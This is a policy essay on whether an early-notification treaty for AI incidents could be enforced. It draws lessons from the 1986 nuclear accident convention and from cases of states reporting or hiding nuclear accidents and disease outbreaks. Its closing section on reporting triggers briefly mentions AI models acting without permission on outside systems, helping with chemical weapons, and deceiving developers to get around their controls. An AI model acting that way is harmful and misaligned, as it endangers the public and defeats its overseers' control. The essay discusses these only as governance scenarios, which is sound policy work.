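# Can an early notification convention for AI incidents be enforced?

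## What the 1986 nuclear accident convention requires

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a treaty that requires states to warn one another of nuclear accidents that may spread radiation across a border. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, adopted it in Vienna in September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. A full notification duty legally obliges a state to tell other states or an international body about an incident within a set time. The convention creates the obligation but sets no time limit, requiring only that a state give its warning "forthwith". It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and most countries have joined it. Its lack of enforcement and its wide membership are both relevant to drafting a similar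 duty for serious AI incidents, for which the United States and China announced an alert channel in 2026.

### The delay after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl happened early on Saturday 26 April 1986, during an experiment on whether Unit 4's turbine could supply emergency power while slowing down. Chernobyl History's *The Chernobyl accident* gives the time of the explosion as 1:23 a.m., while GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* puts the experiment at 1:24. Moscow did not warn Sweden that day or on Sunday, when rain fell over parts of Sweden and the wind blew from the south-east.

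Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own radiation detectors. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* reports that the first employee to arrive at the Forsmark nuclear power plant set off a radiation alarm just before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April. At 7:30 the operations manager heard that detectors had reacted to an employee's shoes, and about an hour later the management raised the alert level and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. They thought the leak might be at Forsmark. A Swedish chronology in the National Security Archive shows that the news reached the radiation protection authority at around 10 a.m. Staff searched the plant, including the chimney, while managers at another Swedish nuclear company suspected one of their own laboratories. According to an eyewitness in WISE's *Accident and immediate consequences*, the Swedes had not ruled out Forsmark until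 about 3:30 p.m.

Physical evidence pointed Swedish experts to a source in the east. They reviewed 72 hours of wind data, as RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* describes. Sweden's defence research institute also ran a network of air-sampling stations, which proved essential for the early mapping of the fallout, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety*.

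Sweden then pressed Moscow for an explanation for "a full day", according to the newspaper account in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. At 20:00 Radio Moscow broadcast a 44-word statement from Tass, the Soviet news agency. It began, "An accident has occurred at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant", and Tass went on to say that one reactor had been damaged and measures were under way, according to the version a former Reuters correspondent gives in The Baron's *Memories of Chernobyl 40 years on* (2026). Many people in Kiev first heard of the accident on the television news that evening, judging by a teacher UPI (1986) reached by telephone. Tass also claimed that the accident was the first of its kind in the Soviet Union, but UPI cited a 1957 accident at a remote plutonium plant, which had reportedly contaminated a wide area and which Moscow had evidently still not admitted.

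The statement came more than 66 hours after the explosion. Instruments in Sweden, Finland and Norway had picked up the fallout by roughly half a day before it, so staying silent after that concealed very little.

### Five months from accident to treaty

On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts. Experts from 62 member states and representatives of ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The experts drafted two treaties, the notification convention and a companion on assistance after an accident. The agency's General Conference met in special session from 24 to 26 September, adopted the notification convention and opened it for signature on the last day.

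Some of this speed came from the final clauses, which a drafter in a hurry could copy. Under Article 12, the convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signing, without ratifying. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Article 13 let other states apply the text provisionally while they completed their own procedures. The United Kingdom did this from the day it signed, and did not ratify until February 1990. The rest of the speed probably came from the content. The convention did not provide for foreign inspectors, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union or the United States accepting them as quickly.

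The convention took effect on 27 October 1986. The agency's own circular, IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), gives this date, based on the thirty days from 26 September, when the three states consented. ECOLEX's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an entry in a database of environmental law, gives 27 October 1987. The Dutch record also contradicts the 1987 date, since it has the convention in force for Finland on 11 January 1987 and for the Soviet Union on 24 January.

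### What the articles oblige a state to do

The treaty has 17 articles and fits on seven pages, including the contents list, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

Article 1 sets the trigger, the fact or judgement that starts the duty to report and its deadline. An accident must involve a facility or activity of a state party, or of persons or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel-cycle plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes in medicine, industry, farming and research, and the isotopes that power some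 spacecraft. The state must report even if a private company owns or runs the plant.

The weak point is the word "significance", because Article 1 sets no threshold for dose or quantity of radioactivity and names no body to apply the test. Article 2 places the duty to notify on the state responsible for the facility, so that state judges whether its accident is significant for other states, and in the first hours it judges alone. It also has the most to lose from deciding that it is. A neighbour can contest the judgement afterwards, but by then the warning is no longer useful. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected when they joined, declaring that states should report every accident, including those with purely domestic consequences. Their version would have removed the judgement about other countries, but it would also have produced many more reports of accidents that no neighbour needed to hear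 about.

Article 2 divides reporting into two steps. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every affected state (one in which the accident does or may do harm), and tell them what kind of accident it was, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It may do this directly or through the agency. It must then "promptly" supply whatever information would help those states to limit the consequences. The article doesn't define either word in hours, or specify whether the time runs from the accident or from when the government learns of it, which may be much later if the plant's managers are slow to report it. A 66-hour delay in notification would fail any ordinary reading of "forthwith", but a 12-hour delay while plant staff were still working out what had happened would be open to argument.

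Under Article 3, states "may" report all other accidents but are not obliged to. These include accidents with nuclear weapons, which the list in Article 1 leaves out. The five nuclear-weapon states of the time (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) declared that they were ready to report such accidents voluntarily. India called the convention defective because it imposed no duty to report accidents involving nuclear weapons or weapon tests, and said it ratified only in view of these "solemn assurances". Egypt and Sri Lanka stated that they interpreted the treaty's scope in light of the same promises. The United Kingdom affirmed its promise in writing when it ratified.

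Under Article 4, the IAEA must immediately pass any notification it receives to the parties, its other member states, any other state that the release may affect and the relevant international organisations. It must also give the further details to those who ask for them. These duties all depend on "a notification received", and nothing in the article authorises the agency to announce an accident that the responsible state has not reported.

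Article 5 lists the contents of the second, fuller report:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the general character of the release: its probable physical and chemical form, its quantity and composition, and its effective height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
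- results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site, under way or planned
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time

The state has to provide only such of these data as are "then available" to it, and must add to them as the emergency develops. This is sensible, because requiring a complete account would give governments a reason to wait until they had one. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

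Article 6 obliges a state to answer follow-up questions from affected states, as far as is reasonably practicable. But the wording places this duty on a party "providing information" under Article 2, so it does not clearly bind a government that has reported nothing. If the convention had been in force on the afternoon of 28 April 1986, Sweden could have complained that Moscow was in breach of Article 2, but it would have had no clear right to an answer under Article 6. The gap may be an accident of drafting, but neighbouring states most need to ask questions when they have received no report.

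Article 7 requires each party to name a point of contact and its competent authorities, the national offices that send and receive notifications. The contact points and a counterpart inside the IAEA must be reachable at all times, and the agency keeps the list up to date. Without these arrangements, a government that wanted to warn its neighbours would first have to find out whom to call.

### Disputes, and the states that opted out

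Under Article 11, states that disagree about what the convention means or how a party has applied it must first consult. If they do not settle the dispute within a year, any of them may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. If they choose arbitration and cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, a party may ask the court's president or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators. Paragraph 3 allows a state to declare, on joining, that it rejects one or both procedures. Other parties are then not bound by those procedures in disputes with that state.

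The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations, including the World Health Organization. In the Dutch record, 37 of the states have opted out of binding dispute settlement, though Iraq did so only in part, objecting to arbitrators appointed from outside. The record has no entry for Liberia, so the number of opt-outs could be 38. The IAEA's list of reservations, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, includes a typical declaration, in which Algeria rejects both arbitration and court proceedings unless all parties to the dispute agree to them.

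More than a quarter of the states have opted out of binding settlement, including China, France, Russia, the United States, India, Israel and Pakistan. Of the five powers that made the voluntary promise about other accidents, only the United Kingdom has not opted out. The OECD agency lists 31 parties with at least one operating nuclear power plant, and 14 of them have opted out. Sweden accepts binding settlement but Russia does not, so neither of the two countries at the centre of the 1986 delay could take the other to a court or tribunal under this treaty without the other's consent.

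### Compliance, verification and enforcement

A state complies with a rule when its behaviour matches what the rule requires, whatever its reasons. If Article 2 had existed, a Soviet telegram to Stockholm and Vienna on that Saturday morning would have complied with it, even if Moscow had sent the telegram only because it expected Swedish instruments to detect the fallout by Monday. A party that has no accidents complies with Article 2 without doing anything. A long list of parties with no known breach is therefore weak evidence that the treaty changes what governments do, and the accidents that followed provide better evidence.

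The convention has no procedure for verification, meaning checks by others on whether a party has done what it promised, including whether it has failed to report an accident. No article lets the IAEA or a neighbouring country enter a plant or examine its records. The closest provision is Article 8, which requires the agency, on request, to study whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible for a party that has no nuclear activities and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme. This covers only a few countries, and the neighbours concerned owe no report under the convention anyway. In 1986 the check came from a gate monitor at the Forsmark plant, which was there to protect the plant's own staff.

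Enforcement means consequences that make breaking a rule worse for a state than following it. The convention provides almost none. No body is responsible for determining whether a party has broken Article 2, so a ruling could come only from a dispute that another state brings, after at least a year, against a state that has not opted out of the dispute procedure. Even then, the convention sets no penalty, such as a fine, a suspension of rights or the loss of the agency's help. A government that hides an accident may still lose trust, but the treaty adds to that only by giving others a clear rule by which to judge its silence.

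An AI version could copy the permanent contact points and the two-step report almost unchanged, but most of the rest would have to be new. It would need a definition of a reportable incident (an event that meets the agreed test for notification) that leaves governments less discretion than "significance for another State". Such incidents will usually begin inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The home state, which has legal authority over the developer's headquarters, would therefore first have to require the company to report incidents to the state's competent authority. That authority would then have to work out which states to warn, although the model may be running in dozens of countries and there is no equivalent of wind direction to show which ones are at risk. Other parties would need a way to find out when a state has failed to report, since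 an AI incident might leave nothing that a neighbour's instruments could detect. Governments would also need a reason to expect that reporting an incident will harm them less than concealing it.

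## How states have kept and broken duties to report accidents and outbreaks

Few accidents since 1986 have tested the nuclear early notification convention. The clearest tests are the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 and an explosion at a Russian missile range in 2019. Infectious disease provides more cases, because outbreaks are frequent and a separate treaty, the International Health Regulations, has required states to report the dangerous ones since 2007.

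A government may fail to report an event for one of four reasons. It may not know what has happened. It may know, but doubt that the event meets the test for notification. It may fear that a report would reduce trade and travel or bring blame. Or it may want to keep the facts themselves secret. The last two overlap, since people mostly hide things out of fear, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart. But a government that fears the consequences of reporting might report if they were less severe, while one guarding a military secret probably would not. Better contact arrangements and instruments help governments learn what has happened, and a sharper definition helps them judge whether an event must be reported, but neither does much about fear or secrecy.

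### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan at 05:46 UTC, and a tsunami followed within the hour. The tsunami knocked out most of the safety equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and fuel melted in three reactors. According to the IAEA's report to its board (IAEA 2011), its seismic safety centre alerted the agency's duty manager at 06:42. At 07:21 he reached the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator and its official contact point under the convention. The IAEA therefore made the first contact, about an hour and a half after the earthquake.

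The report's timeline is unclear about when Japan's first formal message arrived. In one entry, the IAEA published it for other states at 08:06, but in a later entry the first message arrived at 08:45 and mentioned only Onagawa, a different plant. The first message to mention Fukushima Daiichi arrived at 09:45, four hours after the earthquake. Six minutes earlier, the IAEA had asked weather centres to model a possible release from the plant.

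Japan probably didn't know much more than it sent, although four hours looks slow for a duty to notify "forthwith". The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, later simulated the accident, and an IAEA expert mission published the results. In the simulation, core damage in Unit 1 began about four hours after the reactor shut down, which is roughly when Japan named the plant. The operators were working in darkness with almost no instruments, and the earthquake and tsunami had disabled the monitoring equipment outside the plant. News of visible events travelled quickly. Unit 3 exploded at 11:01 local time on 14 March, and the IAEA sent confirmation to every contact point 44 minutes later. By early June Japan had sent more than 950 messages.

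Other governments waited longer for answers. The first request about the safety of Japan's reactors reached the IAEA at 08:56 on the first day, and the agency sent its first replies to such requests at 15:00. A week later its director general flew to Tokyo and stressed the need for transparency and timely official information, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to do better. The agency also posted liaison officers there to improve communication with NISA. All this was put diplomatically, but it suggests that the agency had not been getting the information it wanted in the first week. Its expert mission praised Japan's emergency system overall but warned that complicated structures can delay urgent decisions.

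Japan reported the Fukushima accident under Article 3, the convention's voluntary article, according to a footnote in the IAEA's report. It did so even though this was the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl. The choice of article made little practical difference at the time, because the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes the convention. But it meant that Japan never had to concede that the accident was significant for the safety of another state.

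In June 2011, AFP reported in *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* that Tokyo "never implemented the convention" on nuclear emergencies. The story concerns the other 1986 treaty, on assistance after an accident, so it is not evidence that Japan failed to notify anyone. A version on a blog, *IAEA criticism of Japan reaction after* (2011), names that treaty, and the IAEA's footnote confirms that Japan did not invoke it. On 15 March, Japan asked the agency for experts in environmental monitoring and the health effects of radiation, but it made the request outside the assistance convention.

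Neighbouring countries had a stronger complaint in April, when the plant's operator began pumping contaminated water into the Pacific. South Korea and China criticised Japan for giving no advance warning. Japan told the IAEA that it was discharging 11,500 tonnes, according to the agency's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011). The operator released a total of 10,393 tons between 4 and 10 April, and radioactivity in some samples was about 100 times the legal limit, according to *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated* in Maclean's.

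Japan had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo, but only hours before the pumping started. According to the Kyodo report *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2011), Foreign Minister Takeaki Matsumoto said the discharge posed no significant threat to health and did not violate the 1986 convention. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano said Japan had contacted the IAEA instead of individual neighbours because the plant was on the Pacific coast and the water would not immediately contaminate other countries. South Korea said it would ask to test the seawater itself if necessary, and a NISA spokesman apologised for the anxiety.

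Japan planned the discharge, so ignorance cannot explain this case. The government judged that the water did not matter enough to other countries to require warning each of them, and Article 1 left that judgement to Japan. It may well have been right about the radiation. But South Korea wanted to decide for itself whether to worry, and a few hours' notice to its diplomats gave it very little chance to do so.

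### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. Within days 27 other European countries had found it too, at up to about 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). These were the highest levels of the isotope in Europe since Chernobyl, though too low to endanger the public. The Milan laboratory can detect less than a millionth of that peak. It belongs to an informal network that European laboratories built up after 1986 to share such readings quickly.

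No government had announced an accident. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region whether anything had happened on their territory that could explain the cloud, and none reported such an event.

Scientists then worked out the source from the measurements. In November France's Institute of Radioprotection and Nuclear Safety used a model of air movements to trace the release to the Volga and Ural regions of Russia. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) brought together about 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of fallout on the ground. Romania's readings were especially useful because its stations took several a day, while most European stations took one a week. They showed a short plume crossing the country from east to west between 29 September and 3 October.

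The estimated release was about 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion radioactive decays per second. That is far too much for a medical source, and a reactor accident would have released many other isotopes as well. The remaining candidate was a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, and the study pointed to the southern Urals and possibly to Mayak, a large nuclear complex there. The ratio of two ruthenium isotopes showed that the fuel had left its reactor no more than about two years earlier, whereas most plants wait at least four years before reprocessing. Mayak had a reason to use fresher fuel, because it had agreed to make a cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, and older fuel would not yield one strong enough. The experiment's leaders wrote to collaborators in December 2017 that "unexpected problems occurred" during purification at Mayak, and they cancelled the project two months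 later.

Russian institutions disagreed at first. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident as Monitors Record Abnormal Radiation Levels* (2017) reports that the national weather service announced on 21 November that it had recorded extreme radiation levels in the Urals two months before. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, had said weeks earlier that radiation was normal. On 22 November it denied that the ruthenium had come from any of its sites and said that none of them had had an incident in September or October.

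Rosatom answered the 2019 study at more length in a statement in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. It argued that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms at the plant and forced an evacuation, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 Mayak employees and found no excess exposure. It added that the material used in the cerium work contained barely any ruthenium. Outsiders had no means of checking most of these claims. The soil evidence is mixed. Measurements for a Russian Academy of Sciences commission found little contamination around Mayak. A French non-governmental organisation took eight soil samples outside the restricted zone and found significant ruthenium in only one, but that one lay along the plume's likely path.

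The commission included foreign scientists and met twice in 2018. It agreed that the release had been large, at around 100 terabecquerels, but not on where it came from. According to Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French nuclear safety official who attended, all the foreign members thought the source was in the Mayak region, and the Russian members disagreed. The chairman, Leonid Bolshov, thought a satellite burning up was a better explanation, although international officials had confirmed that no satellite with a suitable power source had come down at the time. Lachaume did not expect a final report.

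Given Mayak's history, a military explanation was also possible. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested it by measuring the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna. Fuel for making weapons plutonium spends less time in a reactor than fuel for generating electricity, so the two contain different proportions of these isotopes after use. The proportions on the Vienna filter matched those in used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, and Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. If that is right, the silence probably concealed an industrial activity and is less likely to have been meant to protect a weapons programme.

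It is still hard to say why Russia did not report the accident. The managers at Mayak may have kept it from the government at first. Hopp and colleagues cite an inspector from Russia's nuclear regulator who visited in November and said he saw no anomalies from the month before. It is much less plausible that the government still did not know after half of Europe had published its readings, and the later denials seem to reflect fear of blame or an intention to conceal.

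Russia could also have argued that Article 2 did not apply, though it never needed to. The cloud crossed many borders but endangered nobody, so it is debatable whether it was ever of "radiological safety significance" to another state. If it was not, the article did not apply even if the whole cloud came from Mayak. Rosatom's 2019 statement that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants is compatible with this reading, but the company also denied any accident.

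Very little happened to Russia as a result. Lachaume thought the release should be rated 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-level scale of nuclear events, on which the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 was a 5. But according to Physics Today, the agency assigns no rating until a member state reports an event on its territory. Because no state has done so, the release has no official rating, although it was probably the largest ever from a civilian reprocessing plant.

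### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Russian officials said they had been testing a rocket with "isotope power sources", according to The Barents Observer's *Russia’s Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion*. Foreign experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik. Russia did not try to keep the accident wholly secret, and could not have done so, because the nearby city of Severodvinsk first reported a rise in radiation.

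The dispute was over data from the worldwide sensor network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect secret nuclear tests. Some of the sensors collect radioactive particles from the air. Each host country operates the sensors on its territory and sends the readings to Vienna. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) explains that the operator in Russia is the defence ministry, which had also carried out the missile test.

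Four of the CTBTO's stations detected the explosion. The two Russian particle stations nearest to it, Dubna and Kirov, then stopped sending data on 10 August, according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The Moscow Times (2019) adds that a CTBTO simulation showed the plume reaching Zalesovo that day, although Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was well outside its path. Russian officials told the CTBTO that Dubna and Kirov had "communication and network issues".

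Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) called the Russian explanation vague, and four stations failing within days of a nuclear accident would be a remarkable coincidence. Network faults do happen, though, and analysts admitted at the time that they could not prove tampering. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, an American research institute on weapons proliferation, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia apparently did not want others to know about a possible release. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought that it wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. Particles in the air can reveal what kind of reactor or power source released them. Dubna and Kirov were working again later in August and began sending the missing readings. This weakens the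 case for concealment a little, though outsiders had no independent copy to compare the readings with.

Nyonoksa is the most likely case of deliberate concealment among the nuclear accidents, and Russia seems to have concealed the nature of the device. A promise of lenient treatment would not have changed that decision. It is less clear that Russia broke the 1986 convention. Article 1 could cover a reactor in a missile, but it covers isotope power sources only in certain uses, and nobody has shown that a significant release reached another country. A state can therefore withhold the information its neighbours most want and still have a reasonable argument that it complied with the convention.

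### SARS and the International Health Regulations

The outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003 exposed a gap in the rules for reporting disease, as Chernobyl had for nuclear accidents. People in Guangdong, a province in southern China, began to fall ill with the then-unknown pneumonia in November 2002. China had no treaty duty to report it because the International Health Regulations then in force, which dated from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

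The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, heard through informal channels on 10 February 2003 about the outbreak later named SARS, and asked the Chinese government about it. The health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In early April China's health minister was still saying the disease was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals held far more patients than the official count. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's total from 37 cases to 339. Doctors in Guangdong had not recognized the disease at first, but by April officials in Beijing were hiding known cases.

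WHO's member states rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It binds nearly every country. A state must notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", roughly an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Annex 2 turns this into four questions:

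- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or any new type of human influenza, without going through the questions. This test is much firmer than "significance for another State", because the questions are fairly concrete and officials need not be certain about any outcome. Oddly, under the last question the prospect of trade and travel restrictions counts in favour of reporting, although it is a government's main reason to stay silent.

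The 24-hour deadline starts once the national authorities have assessed the event. Under a separate provision of the regulations, they should assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government can therefore give notice three days after the first report reaches the capital and still be on time, even if a hospital or provincial office had already delayed that report.

The International Health Regulations differ most from the 1986 nuclear convention in what they let the international body do when a state has reported nothing. Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from other sources, such as journalists, laboratories and other governments. Under Article 10, it must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. The 1986 convention gives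 the IAEA no such power. However, WHO cannot send inspectors into a country without its consent, and the regulations contain no penalties.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 has been the hardest test of the new rules so far. At its members' request, WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel's main report, from May 2021, reconstructed the first weeks of the outbreak.

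In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, a city in central China, noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to its hospitals, and these soon leaked. The next day the commission announced 27 cases. WHO picked up the news from that announcement and from ProMED, an online service that circulates reports of outbreaks. It asked the Chinese authorities for verification on 1 January. They replied on 3 January with details of 44 cases, after the 24-hour deadline set by the International Health Regulations.

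The right to use unofficial reports let WHO start asking questions within a day of the first public notice. In 2003, it had learned of SARS about three months after the first cases. But the answers came late and omitted the most important information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January 2020, but the genome became public only on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, a week after Thailand had found the first case outside China.

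There was more than one cause. The doctors who saw the first patients could not have known that the virus was new. But by 30 December the outbreak was plainly unusual and arguably serious, which would have been enough to require notification under Annex 2, and officials are unlikely to have doubted this for long. Fear is a more plausible explanation for the local response. Wuhan police reprimanded doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues. Li later died of the disease. What the national government knew, and when, is still disputed.

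The panel did not blame China alone for the delay. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Many governments then did little until March, although they already had the warning that the regulations exist to provide. Notification in December would have helped only to the extent that someone acted on it.

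### South Africa and Omicron

South Africa complied with the International Health Regulations and suffered for it. Scientists there and in Botswana found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then the United Kingdom had suspended flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and the United States, the European Union and many others followed within days. The South African foreign ministry complained that these governments were punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

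The travel bans probably did little to delay Omicron's spread. Dutch laboratories soon found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it was in Europe before South Africa reported it. Nobody in the Netherlands had examined those samples yet, so the country had not been hiding anything. South Africa, which looked first, lost its flights at the start of the summer tourist season. The United Kingdom and the United States lifted their bans in December.

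The regulations try to restrain this sort of reaction. A state that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. But a government facing a new variant will usually worry more about its own voters than about WHO's opinion, and it faces no penalty if its reasons are weak. The case shows that health ministries elsewhere could realistically expect punishment for reporting, though not that punishment stops reports, since South Africa reported anyway.

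WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also create a committee of states to oversee how countries carry out the rules, but it can only advise and help. The amendments keep the 24-hour deadline and add no penalties. A new mechanism coordinates funding for poorer countries to improve their surveillance, which should help where states fail to report outbreaks because they haven't detected them. The amendments don't compensate countries that lose flights after reporting, as South Africa did.

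### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

States can fail to meet even a reporting duty that requires nothing urgent or embarrassing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons, has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to build confidence by exchanging yearly declarations, which now cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. The declarations are due by 15 April, but the obligation is political, not legal. A state with nothing to declare can say so by ticking a few boxes.

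For decades most parties filed no declarations. The share that files passed half only in the early 2020s and has since stayed somewhat above it. Many of the states that don't file are small, have no programme of any kind and lack an official whose job it is to fill in the forms, a reason that doesn't fit any of the four causes well. Most are probably not hiding weapons. A missing declaration would stand out if nearly every state filed, but dozens are missing every year, so the other parties can learn almost nothing from one.

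Even if every state filed its declarations, some could still leave out violations. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and it kept to this account when the United States challenged it the following year. When it began filing declarations in 1987, it omitted its biological weapons programme, then the largest in the world. The government knew what had happened at Sverdlovsk and could not have doubted that it mattered, but concealed it until the Soviet Union dissolved. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the outbreak in 1992.

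### The cases nobody knows about

Each of these failures became known because the government could not contain the evidence. Air filters in other countries caught the ruthenium, a surgeon in Beijing talked to journalists, and the notices from Wuhan leaked within hours. A government that contained all such evidence would not appear in the record, so the known cases make concealment look less successful than it is. They probably also make it look clumsier than it is, because clumsy attempts are more likely to fail.

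Instances of compliance are also hard to count. Governments send WHO notices of outbreaks that come to nothing, and few people outside the health ministries hear of them. Nobody can therefore work out what share of reportable events states report in either field. The cases are good evidence of how reporting goes wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

The truth about an accident can come out too late to be useful. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the 1957 nuclear accident at Mayak until 1989.

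## Deciding which AI incidents states must report

Whether other states can enforce a notification duty depends largely on its trigger, the test for which incidents must be reported. To prove a breach, they must show that an incident met the test and that the home state did not report it in time. The vague test in the 1986 nuclear notification convention left it unclear whether Russia had to report the ruthenium release of 2017, even though laboratories across Europe had measured the cloud. A vague trigger in an AI convention would cause the same problem, and other states would have less evidence because the company that had the accident would hold most of the records.

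Drafters therefore need a trigger that outsiders can check afterwards and that takes effect early enough for a warning to be useful. These aims conflict because harm is easy to prove but often comes too late, while governments can argue about what an early worrying test result means.

### Events that could start the duty

Harm is the most familiar trigger, and a government will struggle to deny harm once it is public. But the developer may never see it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can watch a risk develop without being able to confirm what happens downstream. For example, a company might know that its model gave someone expert help with a chemical weapon but never learn what that person did next.

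A near miss is an event that almost caused severe harm. Reports of near misses let other developers fix the same weakness before it hurts anyone, and governments may find them less embarrassing to send than reports of actual harm. But how close an event came to causing harm is a matter of opinion, and a government that doesn't want to report one can always claim that its safeguards would have prevented the harm. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires companies to report near misses as a separate category.

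The duty could also start when a model acts without permission on a computer system outside its test environment. The owner of that system may also have logs, giving outsiders a record that the developer doesn't control. Nobody would have to establish how much damage the model did, or why it acted, before the duty began. Drafters would still have to define "without permission" and decide whether to cover models in public use, whose users sometimes direct them to break into systems.

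Theft of model weights is more clear-cut. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run it in any country without the developer's safeguards, so other states have an obvious interest in knowing about the theft. SB 53 counts such a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, which the developer may never observe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so a convention with the same scope would not cover such thefts. The home state also might not want to admit the loss, especially if it suspects another party to the convention.

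Requiring a report when testing finds a dangerous capability would give the earliest warning. This trigger is also the hardest to enforce, because test results depend on how testers run the test, and a developer can avoid the duty by not testing. Under one related provision of SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

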